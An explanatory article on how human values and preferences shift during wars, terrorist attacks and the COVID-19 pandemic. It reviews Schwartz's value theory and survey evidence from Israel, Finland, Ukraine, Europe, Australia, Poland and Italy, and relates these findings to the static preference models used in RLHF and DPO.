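# Modelling human preferences that change with wars, pandemics and other events

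## What is measured and how alignment methods use it

A preference model is a statistical model that predicts which of several options people will choose. Developers of AI systems fit such models to human judgements, then train a system to produce outputs that the model scores highly. This is a common method of alignment, which aims to make AI systems act as people want. Developers often collect the judgements in a single round, but what people want may change as they live through wars, terrorist attacks and pandemics.

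Asked the same survey question twice, a woman might choose a phone system that keeps her location data private in a quiet year, but one that shares the data with health officials for contact tracing in an epidemic. *Individual Acceptance of Using Health Data for Private and Public Benefit* (Gerdon, Nissenbaum and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar shift in Germany in attitudes to health data. The survey was run in July 2019 and repeated in the spring of 2020, with 3,502 respondents. Acceptance of using personal health data against an outbreak rose notably, while acceptance of several other uses barely changed.

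The survey records only two answers from the woman. Each answer reflects a preference, which is her ordering of these particular options. The preference depends on her values, which are broad goals such as security or independence that she ranks across situations, and on her beliefs, which here means what she takes to be true about the world.

A survey respondent who comes to favour contact tracing during a pandemic may have changed her values, so that security now matters more to her. In that case she should also choose differently on matters unrelated to the virus, such as policing or savings. Or her values may be the same and her beliefs may have changed: she now thinks that infection is likely and that tracing works, and she will switch back if she reads that it doesn't. Her preference can also change while her values and beliefs stay the same, because circumstances have changed what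 the options involve. If tracing has become a condition for visiting her mother in a care home, the wording of the questionnaire is the same, but accepting tracing now also means she can make those visits.

The German result fits a change in beliefs or circumstances better than a general loss of interest in privacy, which should also have raised acceptance of the other uses. *52 Weeks Later* (2023) supports this interpretation. It surveyed about 1,000 people in the United States and 1,000 in Germany in each of three rounds between summer 2020 and summer 2021. It found that privacy remained a concern throughout and that trust in the authorities was essential to confidence in government-backed apps. Such trust is largely a belief about how officials will behave. Neither study measured values directly, which would require a theory of what the values are.

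### Schwartz's theory of basic values

Much of the research on value change uses the theory of psychologist Shalom Schwartz. In *Basic Human Values*, he defines values as desirable goals that apply across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in people's lives. He calls them beliefs, meaning emotionally charged convictions about what is worth pursuing rather than factual beliefs. Values are broader than attitudes and norms, which usually concern a specific action, object or situation. Each person also holds values in an order of priority.

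Schwartz derives ten values from three requirements of human life: bodily needs, coordination with others, and the survival and welfare of groups. He sorts the values into four higher-order categories. In 2012 he and his co-authors divided the same range of values into 19 narrower ones.

| Group | Basic value | What the person seeks | Narrower values (2012) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Thought; action |
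| Openness to change | Stimulation | Excitement, novelty, challenge | Stimulation |
| Openness to change and self-enhancement | Hedonism | Pleasure | Hedonism |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement | Success by social standards | Achievement |
| Self-enhancement | Power | Status, control over people and resources | Dominance; resources; face (borders on security) |
| Conservation | Security | Safety and stability of self and society | Personal; societal |
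| Conservation | Conformity | Restraint from upsetting others or breaking rules | Rules; interpersonal |
| Conservation | Tradition | Respect for custom and religion | Tradition; humility (borders on self-transcendence) |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence | Welfare of people close to oneself | Dependability; caring |
| Self-transcendence | Universalism | Welfare of all people and of nature | Concern; nature; tolerance |

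The values form a circle in which neighbouring values share a motivation and opposite values tend to conflict. Conservation is opposite openness to change, and self-enhancement is opposite self-transcendence. In *The Structure of Intra-Individual Value Change*, Bardi, Lee and colleagues give the example of an employee whose superior asks for something objectionable. Complying serves conformity and security but violates self-direction, and refusing does the reverse. An employee who had come to care more about both sides would face this conflict repeatedly, so the researchers expected a rise on one side of the circle to bring a fall on the other.

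Bardi and her co-authors tested this by questioning the same people twice in four studies: 811 school pupils in and around Germany over nine months, British students over a year and over three months, and a sample of adults. Values changed roughly as the circle predicts. When one value gained importance, its neighbours rose slightly and the opposing values fell. The researchers had subtracted each person's average rating from their scores to measure how important each value was relative to the others. This subtraction forces some values down whenever others go up, but it does not determine which ones fall, so the pattern is still informative. The changes fit the circle only loosely. In the three samples of pupils and students, its two dimensions accounted for only 33 to 36 per cent of the variance in the change scores.

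Anyone updating a preference model can use the circle to check an apparent change in values. If the woman in the epidemic really has come to value security more, her ratings of self-direction and stimulation should have fallen. Asking her how her values have changed is a poor substitute for measuring them twice. In *Perceptions of values over time and why they matter*, participants reported that self-transcendence and self-enhancement had both become more important to them, although the two normally move in opposite directions.

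The 19-value version helps with cases like hers because privacy is not one of the ten values. She may want it for self-direction, or for personal security because she fears what a stalker could do with her location. Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012), in *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, tested the finer division on 6,059 people in ten countries, most of them students, and could tell all 19 values apart. They cite an earlier study in Italy, Spain and Germany in which concern for societal security strongly predicted the view that immigration has bad consequences, while concern for personal security did not predict it. A single "security" score would have hidden this difference. They also warn that distances around the circle may be unequal, so the value opposite another is not necessarily the one it conflicts with most.

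People generally attach more importance to goals they can reach and less to goals that circumstances block. Schwartz holds that security and power are exceptions, becoming more important during hardship and upheaval and less important when people are safe. The theory therefore predicts that an epidemic will push people towards conservation and away from openness to change.

### Pairwise comparisons, reward models and DPO

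Alignment researchers rarely hand out value questionnaires. They typically have a language model write two responses to the same prompt and ask a person, or another model, which is better. Such a question is a pairwise comparison. The usual way to turn a pile of them into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each option a score r and sets the probability that a person chooses A over B at

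P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB))).

Only the difference between the scores matters. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and adding the same amount to both changes nothing.

Suppose the private phone system has a score of 2, and the score of contact tracing is the importance the woman attaches to security multiplied by the benefit she expects from tracing. In the quiet year, the importance and the expected benefit are both 1, so tracing scores 1, the difference is 1, and she picks privacy with probability 0.73. In the epidemic, the benefit she expects rises to 3, so tracing scores 3, the difference is −1, and the probability of picking privacy drops to 0.27. If the importance of security had tripled instead, tracing would also score 3 and the probability would be the same. We therefore cannot determine whether her values or her beliefs changed from her answers to this one question,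 however many times she answers it.

The Bradley-Terry formula is a special case of what *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes as the most common model of imperfectly rational choice in machine learning. The model makes the probability of choosing an option proportional to exp(βU), where U is the option's expected utility and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the person almost always picks the option with the highest expected utility. The Bradley-Terry formula is the case with two options and β = 1.

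A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. Training adjusts the network until the Bradley-Terry formula gives high probability to the choices that raters made. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers then adjust the language model so that it produces high-scoring responses. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. The score of a response is then, up to a constant factor, the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the trained model and its probability under the original model. In their standard forms, both methods give each response a score that does not depend on the date. A response that raters liked in 2019 therefore keeps its score in 2020, which is a problem if raters' newer choices contradict their older ones.

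### How common the static assumption is

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that alignment with human rewards treats preferences as "static, complete, acontextual, and asocial". They also object to using preferences to represent values at all, because people construct their preferences from reasons and values.

Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, tried to count how many papers make these assumptions. They started from four much-cited works on training with human feedback, collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them, ranked these by citations, and discarded those that mention value alignment only in passing. Two of the researchers scored each of the remaining 94. By their count, 79 per cent never define or describe values, 82 per cent use preferences to represent values, and 53 per cent treat values as static.

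The 53 per cent figure is not very reliable. A paper counted as static if it stated that values do not change or did not explain how they change, and the figure does not separate the two. Annotators agreed on this question only 51 per cent of the time, and the measures that correct for chance agreement ranged from 0.02 to 0.20, where 1 is perfect agreement. The 82 per cent figure is more reliable, because annotators agreed 85.5 per cent of the time on whether a paper treats values as preferences. However, the sample was built from papers that cite the founding work on human feedback, so it was bound to lean towards preferences. It also includes no work published after 2024.

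Smart and colleagues would not use Schwartz's theory as the remedy because they consider it too individualistic. They prefer anthropological accounts, in which values take their meaning from particular situations. Their objection is reasonable, particularly for a model meant to serve several cultures. But a developer estimating the size of a shift needs the same measure taken before and after an event, and researchers have taken many such measurements with Schwartz's questionnaires.

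### Kinds of change

Mean-level change is a change in a group's average. If everyone's rating of security rises by one point, the mean rises by one point and the ranking stays the same. Rank-order change is a change in who ranks above whom. If half the group goes up a point and the other half goes down a point, the mean stays the same, but the order may change a lot. Vecchione (2022), in *Basic personal values in the midst of the COVID-19 pandemic in Italy*, questioned 187 people in July 2020, when infections were low, and again in November, during the second wave. He found no mean-level change in any of the four higher-order groups of values, but people differed significantly in how much their own values had changed. A model that tracked only the average would have missed these differences. With 187 people, the study could also have missed a small change in the average.

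Changes also differ in their course over time. A simple equation for one person's score on one value, t weeks into a study, shows the possibilities:

s(t) = a + bt + c + d·exp(−(t − τ)/λ) + noise.

The starting level is a, and b is gradual drift with no particular starting date. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* reports this kind of drift over 11 years, with values changing within individuals, and more so in the younger age groups. The terms with c and d apply only from week τ onwards. This week is the change point, when an abrupt shift occurs, such as the week of an attack. The lasting part of the shift is c, and the temporary part is d, which fades at a speed set by λ. If λ is four weeks, only 5 per cent of d remains after twelve weeks, and a survey taken three months after the event will miss nearly all of it.

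Bardi and Goodwin, in *The Dual Route to Value Change*, give a reason to expect d to be larger than c after most single events. People interpret events through the values they already hold, so their values tend to return to their earlier order once the event has passed. Lasting change usually requires repeated prompts, as when an immigrant hears the language of a new country every day, though one event can be enough if it makes a person think hard about what matters. On this account, a pandemic that disrupts daily life for two years should cause more lasting change than an attack that ends in an afternoon.

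Noise is any difference between answers that isn't caused by a change in preferences. It can come from a misread question, tiredness, or two options that are nearly tied. Under the Bradley-Terry model, noise is common. If the woman's scores had stayed at their quiet-year values and her two answers were independent, there would still have been about a one in five chance that she picked privacy the first time and contact tracing the second.

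## How values change in wars and after attacks

According to Schwartz's theory, people under threat will care more about security and power and less about independence and novelty. Researchers have tested this in Israel, Finland and Ukraine, with conflicting results. In Israel and Finland, people valued security more during a war or just after an attack. In Ukraine, the averages for most values were about the same in 2024 as before Russia's full-scale invasion. Ukrainians' opinions about their country, its leaders and its allies changed more, often by about one point on an eleven-point scale, and some of these changes were still present two years later. A developer with no other information could start by expecting little lasting change in an adult population's average values, a rise in security that may fade within weeks, and large changes in preferences that directly concern the event.

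### Israel and Finland

In *Value changes during war* (2025), Mizrahi, Roziner and Tartakovsky questioned 600 Jewish Israelis aged 18 to 35 several weeks before Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023, and again eight months later, during the war in Gaza. They used Schwartz's finer division of values. Societal security and dominance (power over other people) became more important, while independence of action and achievement became less important. Most of these changes fit Schwartz's circle, but achievement fell while dominance rose, even though achievement and power are neighbours on the circle.

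The changes varied with the threat that people perceived. Among those who felt more threatened themselves, dominance and humility rose more in importance, and concern for the welfare of all people fell more. Among those who feared more for people close to them, independence of action fell less and personal security fell more, perhaps because worrying about others led them to give their own safety a lower priority.

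The abstract gives the direction of these changes but not their size, so a modeller can take only the direction from this study. Statistical significance is little help in estimating the size, because with 600 people answering twice, an average shift of less than a tenth of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely answers spread) would be significant. The study also had no comparison group outside the war. Because it measured values only once after the attack, we can't tell whether a shift was lasting or already fading.

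An earlier study, *Early Adolescents' Value Development at War Time* (Daniel, Fortuna and colleagues, 2013), reports the size of the changes, but it followed only 39 Israelis, aged 13 on average, whose region came under rocket fire in the 2006 war with Hezbollah in Lebanon. The teenagers rated values from −1 (opposed to my principles) to 7 (of supreme importance) on a 44-item version of Schwartz's survey, twice during the fighting, once a week after the ceasefire, and once about six weeks after it. A combined score for tradition, power and security rose from 3.41 to 4.05 among boys and from 3.22 to 3.76 among girls. A combined score for self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, universalism and benevolence fell slightly. Conformity also fell, although it is next to security on Schwartz's circle of values. Daniel and her co-authors suggest that the war had weakened trust in institutions.

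The researchers put the rise in the combined score at 1.49 standard deviations for boys and 1.35 for girls, which is very large for a change in values. These figures match the change divided by the spread of answers in the first round. The spread had nearly doubled by the last round, and using both rounds lowers the effects to about 1.0 and 0.9. Even these lower figures are uncertain, because eight of the 39 teenagers missed the last round and the researchers estimated their answers statistically. About 70 per cent of the boys' rise came between the third round and the last. The group had also spent four weeks of the study at a summer camp in Detroit. Nobody had measured their values before the war, so the first round may already have included some of its effect.

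The rise in the 2006 sample had not faded six weeks after the ceasefire. In Finland, students rated security higher after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but this rise faded much sooner. Verkasalo, Goodwin and Bezmenova (2006), in *Values Following a Major Terrorist Incident*, used Schwartz's ten values to compare matched samples of high-school students (419 in total) and of university students (222 in total). High-school students who answered the day after the attacks rated security higher than those who answered before. In the next two samples, security fell back towards its earlier level. Stimulation was lower after the attacks. Among university students, security also rose and then partly fell back.

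The Finnish samples consisted of different people, so the comparison cannot show who changed, and some of the differences may come from imperfect matching. But two separate comparisons found the same pattern. In the equation from the previous section, the temporary part of the shift, d, was larger than the lasting part, c. A developer who collected preference comparisons in Finland on 12 September 2001 and trained on them for a year would have built a temporary reaction into the model.

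### Ukraine

If threat alone changed values, Ukraine should show the largest shifts. *Nothing Ever Happened?*, a preprint, examines this using two surveys. The European Social Survey uses the same questions with a new sample in each round. Its tenth round took place in Ukraine just before the invasion of February 2022, and its eleventh in 2024. The Life in War Survey is a panel, which means it follows the same people over time.

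Most of the attitudes Ukrainians held in 2024 resembled those before the war, and most of their values had stayed stable. Several theories predict that a severe crisis will make people more conservative, with more conformity, attachment to tradition and solidarity within the group. Ukrainians became more attached to their own group and prayed somewhat more often, but there was no broad conservative shift. Trust in Ukrainian institutions and satisfaction with the government rose in 2022 and had largely returned to their earlier levels by late 2024. Political scientists use the term "rally effect" for such a rise in support for leaders when a country faces an outside threat.

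Although the averages were stable, many individuals' answers changed. People's answers before the war poorly predicted their answers during it, and about as many people moved up as down. Noise could produce much of this pattern, since it also raises about as many answers as it lowers. Daniel and colleagues cite a finding that adults' scores on Schwartz's values correlate at only 0.62 to 0.82 with their own scores from six weeks earlier. The individual shifts in Ukraine are therefore an upper limit on how much people really changed.

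A war may also move people in opposite directions. *Widespread Religious and Spiritual Change Due to War* draws on 1,278 Jewish Israeli students. According to Ynet's *War reshapes faith*, about a quarter had become more religious since the war began and 14 per cent had moved away from faith. The students were describing their own change, which is weaker evidence than measuring it at two points in time. In *Does war unify a divided country?*, Treger, Lavi and colleagues questioned 2,132 Israeli Jews twice, in mid-2023 and mid-2024, and found that their ideological positions had converged. Convergence matters for a preference model even if the average position stays the same, because people who used to disagree now make similar choices.

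*What Are the Consequences of the Russian Invasion on Ukrainian Society?* (Verdoes, 2026) reports how much some attitudes changed between the European Social Survey's Ukrainian rounds of January to February 2022 and April to June 2024.

| Question | Scale | Change in Ukraine, 2022 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional attachment to Ukraine | 0 to 10 | +0.8 |
| The country most needs loyalty towards its leaders | 0 to 4 | almost +1 |
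| Feels closer to one party than to all others | share of people | 34% to 11% |
| Emotional attachment to Europe | 0 to 10 | +1.2 |
| European unification should go further | 0 to 10 | +0.9 |
| Would vote to join the European Union | share of people | 68% to 83% |
| Trust in the United Nations | 0 to 10 | −1 |
| Happiness | 0 to 10 | −0.4 |
| Satisfaction with life | 0 to 10 | −0.1, not significant |
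| Trust in other people | 0 to 10 | no significant change |

The persistent rise in loyalty can be reconciled with the preprint's finding that rally effects had largely gone by late 2024. That finding concerns trust in institutions and satisfaction with the government, whereas Verdoes looks at attachment to the country and loyalty as a principle. Someone can lose patience with a government and still think that a country at war should stand behind its leaders. Verdoes's interviews also took place some months earlier.

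The vote on joining the European Union is a choice between two options, so a Bradley-Terry model can describe it. If everyone who did not favour joining preferred to stay out, the score of joining exceeded the score of staying out by 0.75 before the invasion and by 1.59 in 2024. The shift of 0.83 would turn an even split into roughly 70 to 30. A model fitted to the 2022 answers would still have predicted the majority's choice in 2024, but it would have underestimated the share in favour of joining by 15 percentage points.

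The estimate of how much of this shift the war caused depends on which countries Ukraine is compared with. Verdoes uses two comparisons: Norway, where support for membership rose by 10 points, and Hungary and Slovakia together, where it fell by 4. Subtracting the Norwegian change leaves a rise of 5 points for Ukraine, while subtracting the change in Hungary and Slovakia leaves 19. Neither comparison fully isolates the war's effect, since the invasion also frightened people in countries that Russia did not attack.

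Survey dates matter as well. Verdoes found no significant change in Ukrainians' trust in the European Parliament by 2024. Karakai, Hatsko and colleagues, in *United in Trust*, questioned the same Ukrainians before and after February 2022 and found that this trust had risen, most among people who had felt less European before the war. The rise may have faded by 2024, or the two samples may differ. Neither explanation can be ruled out when each survey uses a new sample.

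### Who the surveys missed

Interviewers in Ukraine could not reach many of the people the war affected most. According to Verdoes, the 2024 round left out areas that Russia partly occupied, areas outside the government's control, and government-controlled areas that were too dangerous for fieldwork. The Ukrainian polls that Baltic Worlds (2026) uses for 2024 and 2025 also cover only territory under government control. A survey inside the country also misses refugees abroad.

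These gaps could hide a real change in values. Suppose a survey cannot reach 15 per cent of the population, and those people have moved one point towards security while everyone else has moved 0.1. The survey will show a shift of 0.1, although the true average is 0.235. This kind of error is plausible because, in the Israeli panel, people who felt more threatened changed more on several values.

Gaps can also make attitudes appear to change when they haven't. If people in the excluded areas felt less European than other Ukrainians before the war, leaving them out would raise average attachment to Europe in the 2024 results. Verdoes accepts that changes in the population, refusals and a wish to give acceptable answers may account for some of the differences. That wish could be strong in wartime, when criticising the country's leaders may feel disloyal.

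In Israel the main problems were the lack of a baseline and the loss of participants. *Psychological function in the context of protracted stress during war* (Greenwald, Katsoty and colleagues, 2026) describes a project with 16,330 participants that began on 15 October 2023, eight days after the Hamas attack, so it has no pre-war measurement of its own. In its paid panel, 83 to 89 per cent of eligible people answered the repeat surveys of the first two months, and 67 to 72 per cent answered after six months and a year. Its largest sample, recruited through online links, fell from 13,842 people to 615 after a year. If those who stayed were coping better than those who left, the later averages will understate distress. The researchers also recruited Arab participants, but the report leaves out those much smaller samples, so its results, like those from Mizrahi and her colleagues' panel, describe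 mostly Jewish Israelis.

### Europeans interviewed around the 2022 invasion

When two surveys are two years apart, other events in between may also have changed people's answers. Some researchers instead compare people interviewed a few days or weeks apart. Klymak and Vlandas (2024) could do this in *Do wars abroad affect attitudes at home?* because European Social Survey interviewers were working in eight countries when Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022: Switzerland, Greece, Italy, Montenegro, North Macedonia, the Netherlands, Norway and Portugal.

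The method resembles a randomised experiment. People interviewed on 20 February did not know the invasion was coming, while those interviewed on 28 February had heard the news. If the interview dates were unrelated to people's views, any difference between the two groups beyond chance is the effect of the invasion. *Unexpected Event during Surveys Design*, by Muñoz, Falcó-Gimeno and Hernández, sets out the assumptions behind this reasoning.

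Klymak and Vlandas estimated the effect with the equation

attitude = α + β × (1 if the interview came after the invasion, otherwise 0) + personal characteristics + country + error.

They estimated β, the average difference in an attitude between people who answered before and after the invasion, adjusting for age, gender, education, income and country of residence. They did this for 12 attitudes, using windows of eight lengths from 7 to 60 days. A shorter window leaves less time for other events to interfere, but it includes fewer people.

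After the invasion, people valued living in a democracy more and were more supportive of reducing income differences, whether measured over a short or a long period. They became less supportive of strong leaders who stand above the law. Support for further European unification rose and then faded. In the first month people viewed immigration's effects on the economy and culture more positively, and after a month they became more willing to admit immigrants. Klymak and Vlandas show the size of each effect only in charts. In an earlier article, *How Russia's invasion of Ukraine has changed public opinion in Europe* (2023), they report that trust in politics also rose, so something like a rally effect appeared in countries that were not at war.

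The design fails when interview dates depend on the kind of person being interviewed. Suppose young people are harder to find at home, so they make up 40 per cent of respondents before an event and 50 per cent after it. If the young rate immigration at 6 out of 10 and everyone else rates it at 5, the average rises from 5.4 to 5.5 although nobody has changed their mind. *Nonrandom Timing, Biased Inference?* points out that the same problem can arise when interviewers work through a country region by region, because people interviewed before the event may live in different regions from those interviewed after it.

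Such errors are common. *Type I Error Inflation in Unexpected Event During Survey Designs* reports more than 45 million tests on surveys from 40 countries, using dates with no event to detect. A sound method should produce a false effect in 5 per cent of such tests, but the usual methods produced one in more than 10 per cent. The main causes were changes in who answered as fieldwork went on and trends already under way.

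Klymak and Vlandas took precautions against both. They weighted people so that the two groups matched on the characteristics they had measured, and they checked whether the results survived when they allowed for a trend. The weighting was necessary because the groups differed significantly on some characteristics beforehand, as they report in a working paper, *The Impact of Russia's Invasion on European Attitudes* (2023). It cannot correct for characteristics that nobody measured, such as how often a person is at home. Another concern is that twelve attitudes and eight windows make 96 estimates, and the charts use 90 per cent confidence intervals, so about ten intervals would exclude zero by chance alone. Several related attitudes did move in the same direction, which is harder to explain by chance. But the evidence is weaker than the comparison with an experiment suggests, and it does not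 show what happened after 60 days.

The 12 attitudes also don't measure basic values. Someone may support democracy more strongly because an authoritarian state has just invaded its neighbour, without ranking freedom any higher as a goal in life. The working paper includes two questions, omitted from the journal article, that come closer to Schwartz's values. After the invasion, people were more likely to say that being free and making their own decisions mattered to them, and less likely to say that they followed traditions and customs. Threat should have had the opposite effect on both answers. But each is a single question rather than a full measure of a value, and the change on tradition was no longer statistically significant over longer windows.

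Ukrainians also moved towards freedom on one question. CEPA, a think tank, reports that the share who preferred a country with limited freedom but high prosperity fell from 30 per cent in 2017 to 24 per cent in 2023. The figures are six years apart, so the change can't be attributed to the invasion alone. Still, a modeller who assumed that war makes people trade freedom for other goods would have adjusted the 2017 figure in the wrong direction.

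Beliefs about the conflict changed more abruptly. *Response to collective threat* describes how Ukrainians of different regions, nationalities and religions came to blame Russia more for the tension after the invasion, while opinion in Belarus changed much less. For a preference model, such beliefs matter most when the options concern the parties to the conflict, and they give no reason to change its predictions about unrelated preferences, such as how people want an assistant to explain a recipe.

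### Why the studies disagree

The delay between an event and the survey explains more of the difference between these results than exposure does. The Finnish students were thousands of kilometres from the attacks and rated security higher the next day, while average values in Ukraine had hardly changed after two years of war. The Finnish rise shrank in later samples, so a survey two years after the attacks might have found no change. The Ukrainian comparison of values has no measurement from the first weeks of the invasion, when a similar rise could have come and gone.

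The Israeli panel showed changes after eight months, which delay does not explain. The war was still going on, so people there were still under threat, but the same was true in Ukraine. Bardi and Goodwin's account, in which repeated prompts produce lasting change, fits the Israeli result better than the Ukrainian one.

People may also get used to danger. *Habituation of Fear*, which covers 18 years of surveys, reports that Israeli Jews feared physical harm less during military confrontations than between them, and that their fear declined as the confrontations accumulated. When interviewers collected the pre-invasion answers in Ukraine, the country had been fighting in its east since 2014 and Russian troops were massing at its border. Ukrainians may already have valued security more than in a quiet year, which would make the later change look small.

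The questionnaires differ too. Mizrahi and her colleagues used the finer set of values and found changes in particular halves of security, power and self-direction. The European Social Survey uses a short questionnaire built around the ten broader values, so its security score may not change if societal security rises while personal security falls.

Age may matter more than any of these factors. The Israeli panel included no one over 35, the teenagers of 2006 were about 13, and the Finnish samples came from schools and universities. The Ukrainian surveys covered adults of all ages, and the Dutch study in the previous section found that values change more in younger adults. This remains a guess, because no study here compared young and old people's answers to the same questions before and after the same attack. But a developer whose raters are mostly in their twenties should allow for a larger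 shift than the Ukrainian averages suggest.

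## How values changed during the COVID-19 pandemic

The pandemic is easier to study than most wars because several research teams had measured people's values before it began and could question the same people again within weeks. In the first weeks of lockdown, people in Poland rated security and obedience to rules slightly higher than before, and pleasure slightly lower. Most of these changes were between 0.1 and 0.3 standard deviations. The rise in the rating of security seems to have faded within a month in Poland, but a similar rise in Australia lasted at least eight months. By 2022, average values in Germany were close to their 2018 levels.

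### A panel that began three years earlier

In *Changes in Personal Values in Pandemic Times*, Daniel, Bardi and colleagues (2022) surveyed Australian adults in 2017, 2018 and 2019, then in April 2020 (2,321 people) and in November and December 2020 (1,442 people). Schwartz's four higher-order groups of values were stable over the first three years. By April 2020, conservation had become more important and openness to change less important. By the end of the year, openness to change had recovered, but conservation had not returned to its old level, and self-transcendence had fallen. People who worried more about the pandemic changed more.

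Openness to change recovered unevenly. In a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, the researchers explain that pleasure and enjoyment were still less important at the end of 2020 than in 2019, while independence and intellectual pursuits had become more important. A preference model that tracked only the four broad groups of values would have missed this difference. It might have predicted correctly how much Australians wanted something new, but not whether they would prefer entertainment or learning.

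This panel is unusually informative because its three pre-pandemic surveys show how much average values move without a major shock and whether they were already drifting. *Personal values found to backflip during COVID-19* (University of Western Australia, 2021) reports that the importance of stimulation was falling before 2020 and then fell faster. Another article from the university, *Our environmental values dropped during COVID but nature helped*, reports that concern for the environment was rising before the pandemic and fell during it.

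Suppose stimulation fell by 0.05 points a year until 2019 and then by 0.15 points over the next year. A researcher who had only the last two surveys would attribute the whole 0.15 to the pandemic, although 0.05 of it would have happened anyway. Now suppose concern for the environment rose by 0.05 points a year until 2019 and then fell by 0.05 over the next year. The pandemic's effect would be −0.10, but a comparison of 2018 with 2020 would show no change. The earlier surveys let us estimate the drift, b, in the equation from the first section separately from the abrupt shift.

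The panel has no comparison group, since the pandemic affected everyone in Australia. The link with worry is the best evidence that the pandemic caused the changes, though anxious people might have been changing for other reasons. Illness probably explains little of the change, because Australia had few infections in 2020. The researchers suggest that social distancing may have kept the changes going.

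A HelloCare article (2021) concluded that Australians had become "less caring", but the data show only that caring for others ranked lower among their values than before. According to Vecchione, the panel used a best-worst survey, in which people see a set of values and pick the most and the least important. One value can therefore gain only if others lose. At the end of 2020, conservation was up, openness to change was back at its earlier level and self-enhancement had not changed. Self-transcendence, which includes caring for others, therefore had to be down, even if Australians cared about others as much as ever.

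### The size of the early changes

The abstract of the Australian study gives the direction of the changes but not their size. The most useful source for sizes is *Changes in values and well-being amidst the COVID-19 pandemic in Poland* (Bojanowska, Kaczmarek and colleagues, 2021). The researchers surveyed 215 Polish adults in June 2019, nine months before the first lockdown, and again two and four weeks into it. Participants read short descriptions of people with particular goals and rated from 1 to 6 how similar each person was to them. Eleven of the 19 narrower values changed significantly, compared with about one expected by chance. The table shows some of the results, with each change divided by the spread of answers in June 2019.

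| Value | June 2019 | Two weeks into lockdown | Four weeks into lockdown | Change after two weeks (SD) | Change after four weeks (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction of thought | 4.84 | 5.02 | 5.05 | +0.25 | +0.29 |
| Conformity to rules | 4.38 | 4.55 | 4.53 | +0.18 | +0.16 |
| Personal security | 4.85 | 4.96 | 4.89 | +0.15 | +0.05 |
| Societal security | 5.00 | 5.11 | 5.05 | +0.13 | +0.06 |
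| Caring for people close to oneself | 4.98 | 5.09 | 5.03 | +0.15 | +0.07 |
| Tradition | 4.22 | 4.20 | 4.22 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Hedonism | 4.21 | 4.09 | 4.04 | −0.13 | −0.19 |

More than half of the rise in each kind of security disappeared between the second week and the fourth. If the whole rise was temporary and faded at a steady rate, λ in our equation was roughly two to two and a half weeks. By the fourth week, security didn't differ significantly from its level in either 2019 or the second week, so we can't tell from this study whether the rise had gone or was just too small to detect with 215 people.

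Part of the rise in security may also reflect how people used the scale. Most ratings went up in lockdown, and the average across all 19 values rose by 0.07 points in the first two weeks. Subtracting this general rise, as Bardi and her co-authors did in their studies of value change, leaves an increase of only 0.04 points for each kind of security after two weeks and none after four. The rise in self-direction of thought and the fall in hedonism remain after the same correction.

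*How personal values follow the societal lockdown due to COVID-19* (Potocan and Nedelko, 2023) reports the opposite pattern among 85 business students in Slovenia. Their ratings of all four higher-order groups of values fell during lockdown and later moved back towards their earlier levels. Opposing values in Schwartz's circle cannot all lose importance relative to one another, so the students probably gave lower ratings in general. A developer who collects ratings rather than comparisons could mistake either pattern for a change in priorities.

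In Poland, self-direction of thought rose more than any other value, contrary to what Schwartz's theory predicts for people under threat. The reason may be that lockdown blocked many pleasures but left people free to think. Self-direction of action, which lockdown restricted, hardly changed. In Australia, independence and intellectual pursuits also gained importance, though only later in the year.

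The Polish sample was not typical of the country. Bojanowska and her co-authors started with 1,161 people whose average age was 45 and ended with 215 whose average age was 55. Older people faced more danger from the virus, which could have made the changes larger, but values tend to be more stable at that age.

### Averages and individuals

The Italian study of 187 people found no change in average values between July and November 2020. The average changes in the four groups of values were between −0.08 and 0.11 standard deviations, but some people's values changed differently from others'. These differences remained significant when Vecchione separated real change from measurement error, though their size is uncertain. For conservation, the variance of the changes could plausibly have been between 0.09 and 0.91.

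Financial strain explained some of the differences. Forty-four participants found it harder to live on their income than before the pandemic, and the other 143 reported no change. Conservation gained more importance in the first group than in the second. The standardised coefficient was 0.18, which corresponds to a gap of about 0.4 standard deviations of the change scores. If conservation scores had risen by 0.30 points in the first group and fallen by 0.09 in the second, the overall average would have stayed the same. A model with a single conservation score would then match the average but be wrong about both groups, and asking people whether they had lost income would correct part of the error.

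Changes in values were also linked to behaviour. Participants whose conservation values had risen reported more behaviour that expresses them, such as obeying traffic rules when breaking them would be harmless, even after Vecchione controlled for their values in July. For a preference model, this suggests that a change in values measured by a questionnaire can carry over into choices. However, he measured behaviour only in November, so the behaviour may have come first. One of the conservation items also asked about steps to avoid getting sick, such as wearing masks, which people may take in a pandemic regardless of their values.

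The study is also limited because participants had to recall their earlier finances, 71 per cent of them were women, and their average age was 33. Without a survey from before the pandemic, it can't rule out a large change in the spring of 2020 that was still in place in July.

The Values in Crisis project set out to follow such changes in much larger samples. Welzel, Boehnke and colleagues (2024) describe three possible outcomes in *The Values in Crisis Project*. Fear might push people towards order and authority, or a shared threat might make them more tolerant and more willing to help outsiders. Both might also happen, with anxious people moving the first way and open-minded people the second, which would make society more divided.

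The project surveyed 2,005 people in Germany and 2,033 in the United Kingdom in April and May 2020, and surveyed them again in early 2021 and early 2022. Welzel and his co-authors present the design and the data, but leave testing the three possibilities to later analyses. One weakness of the data for updating a model is that the first survey in Germany began almost five weeks after the lockdown of 22 March. If the rise in security values faded as quickly there as it seems to have in Poland, less than a fifth of it would have been left to measure.

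The panels also lost most of their young participants. Only 44 per cent of the original German participants and 38 per cent of the British ones answered all three surveys. In Germany the share aged 16 to 24 fell from 13 to 4 per cent, and the British figures for ages 18 to 24 are almost the same. Weighting can restore the right share of young people, but it assumes that those who stayed changed in the same way as those who left.

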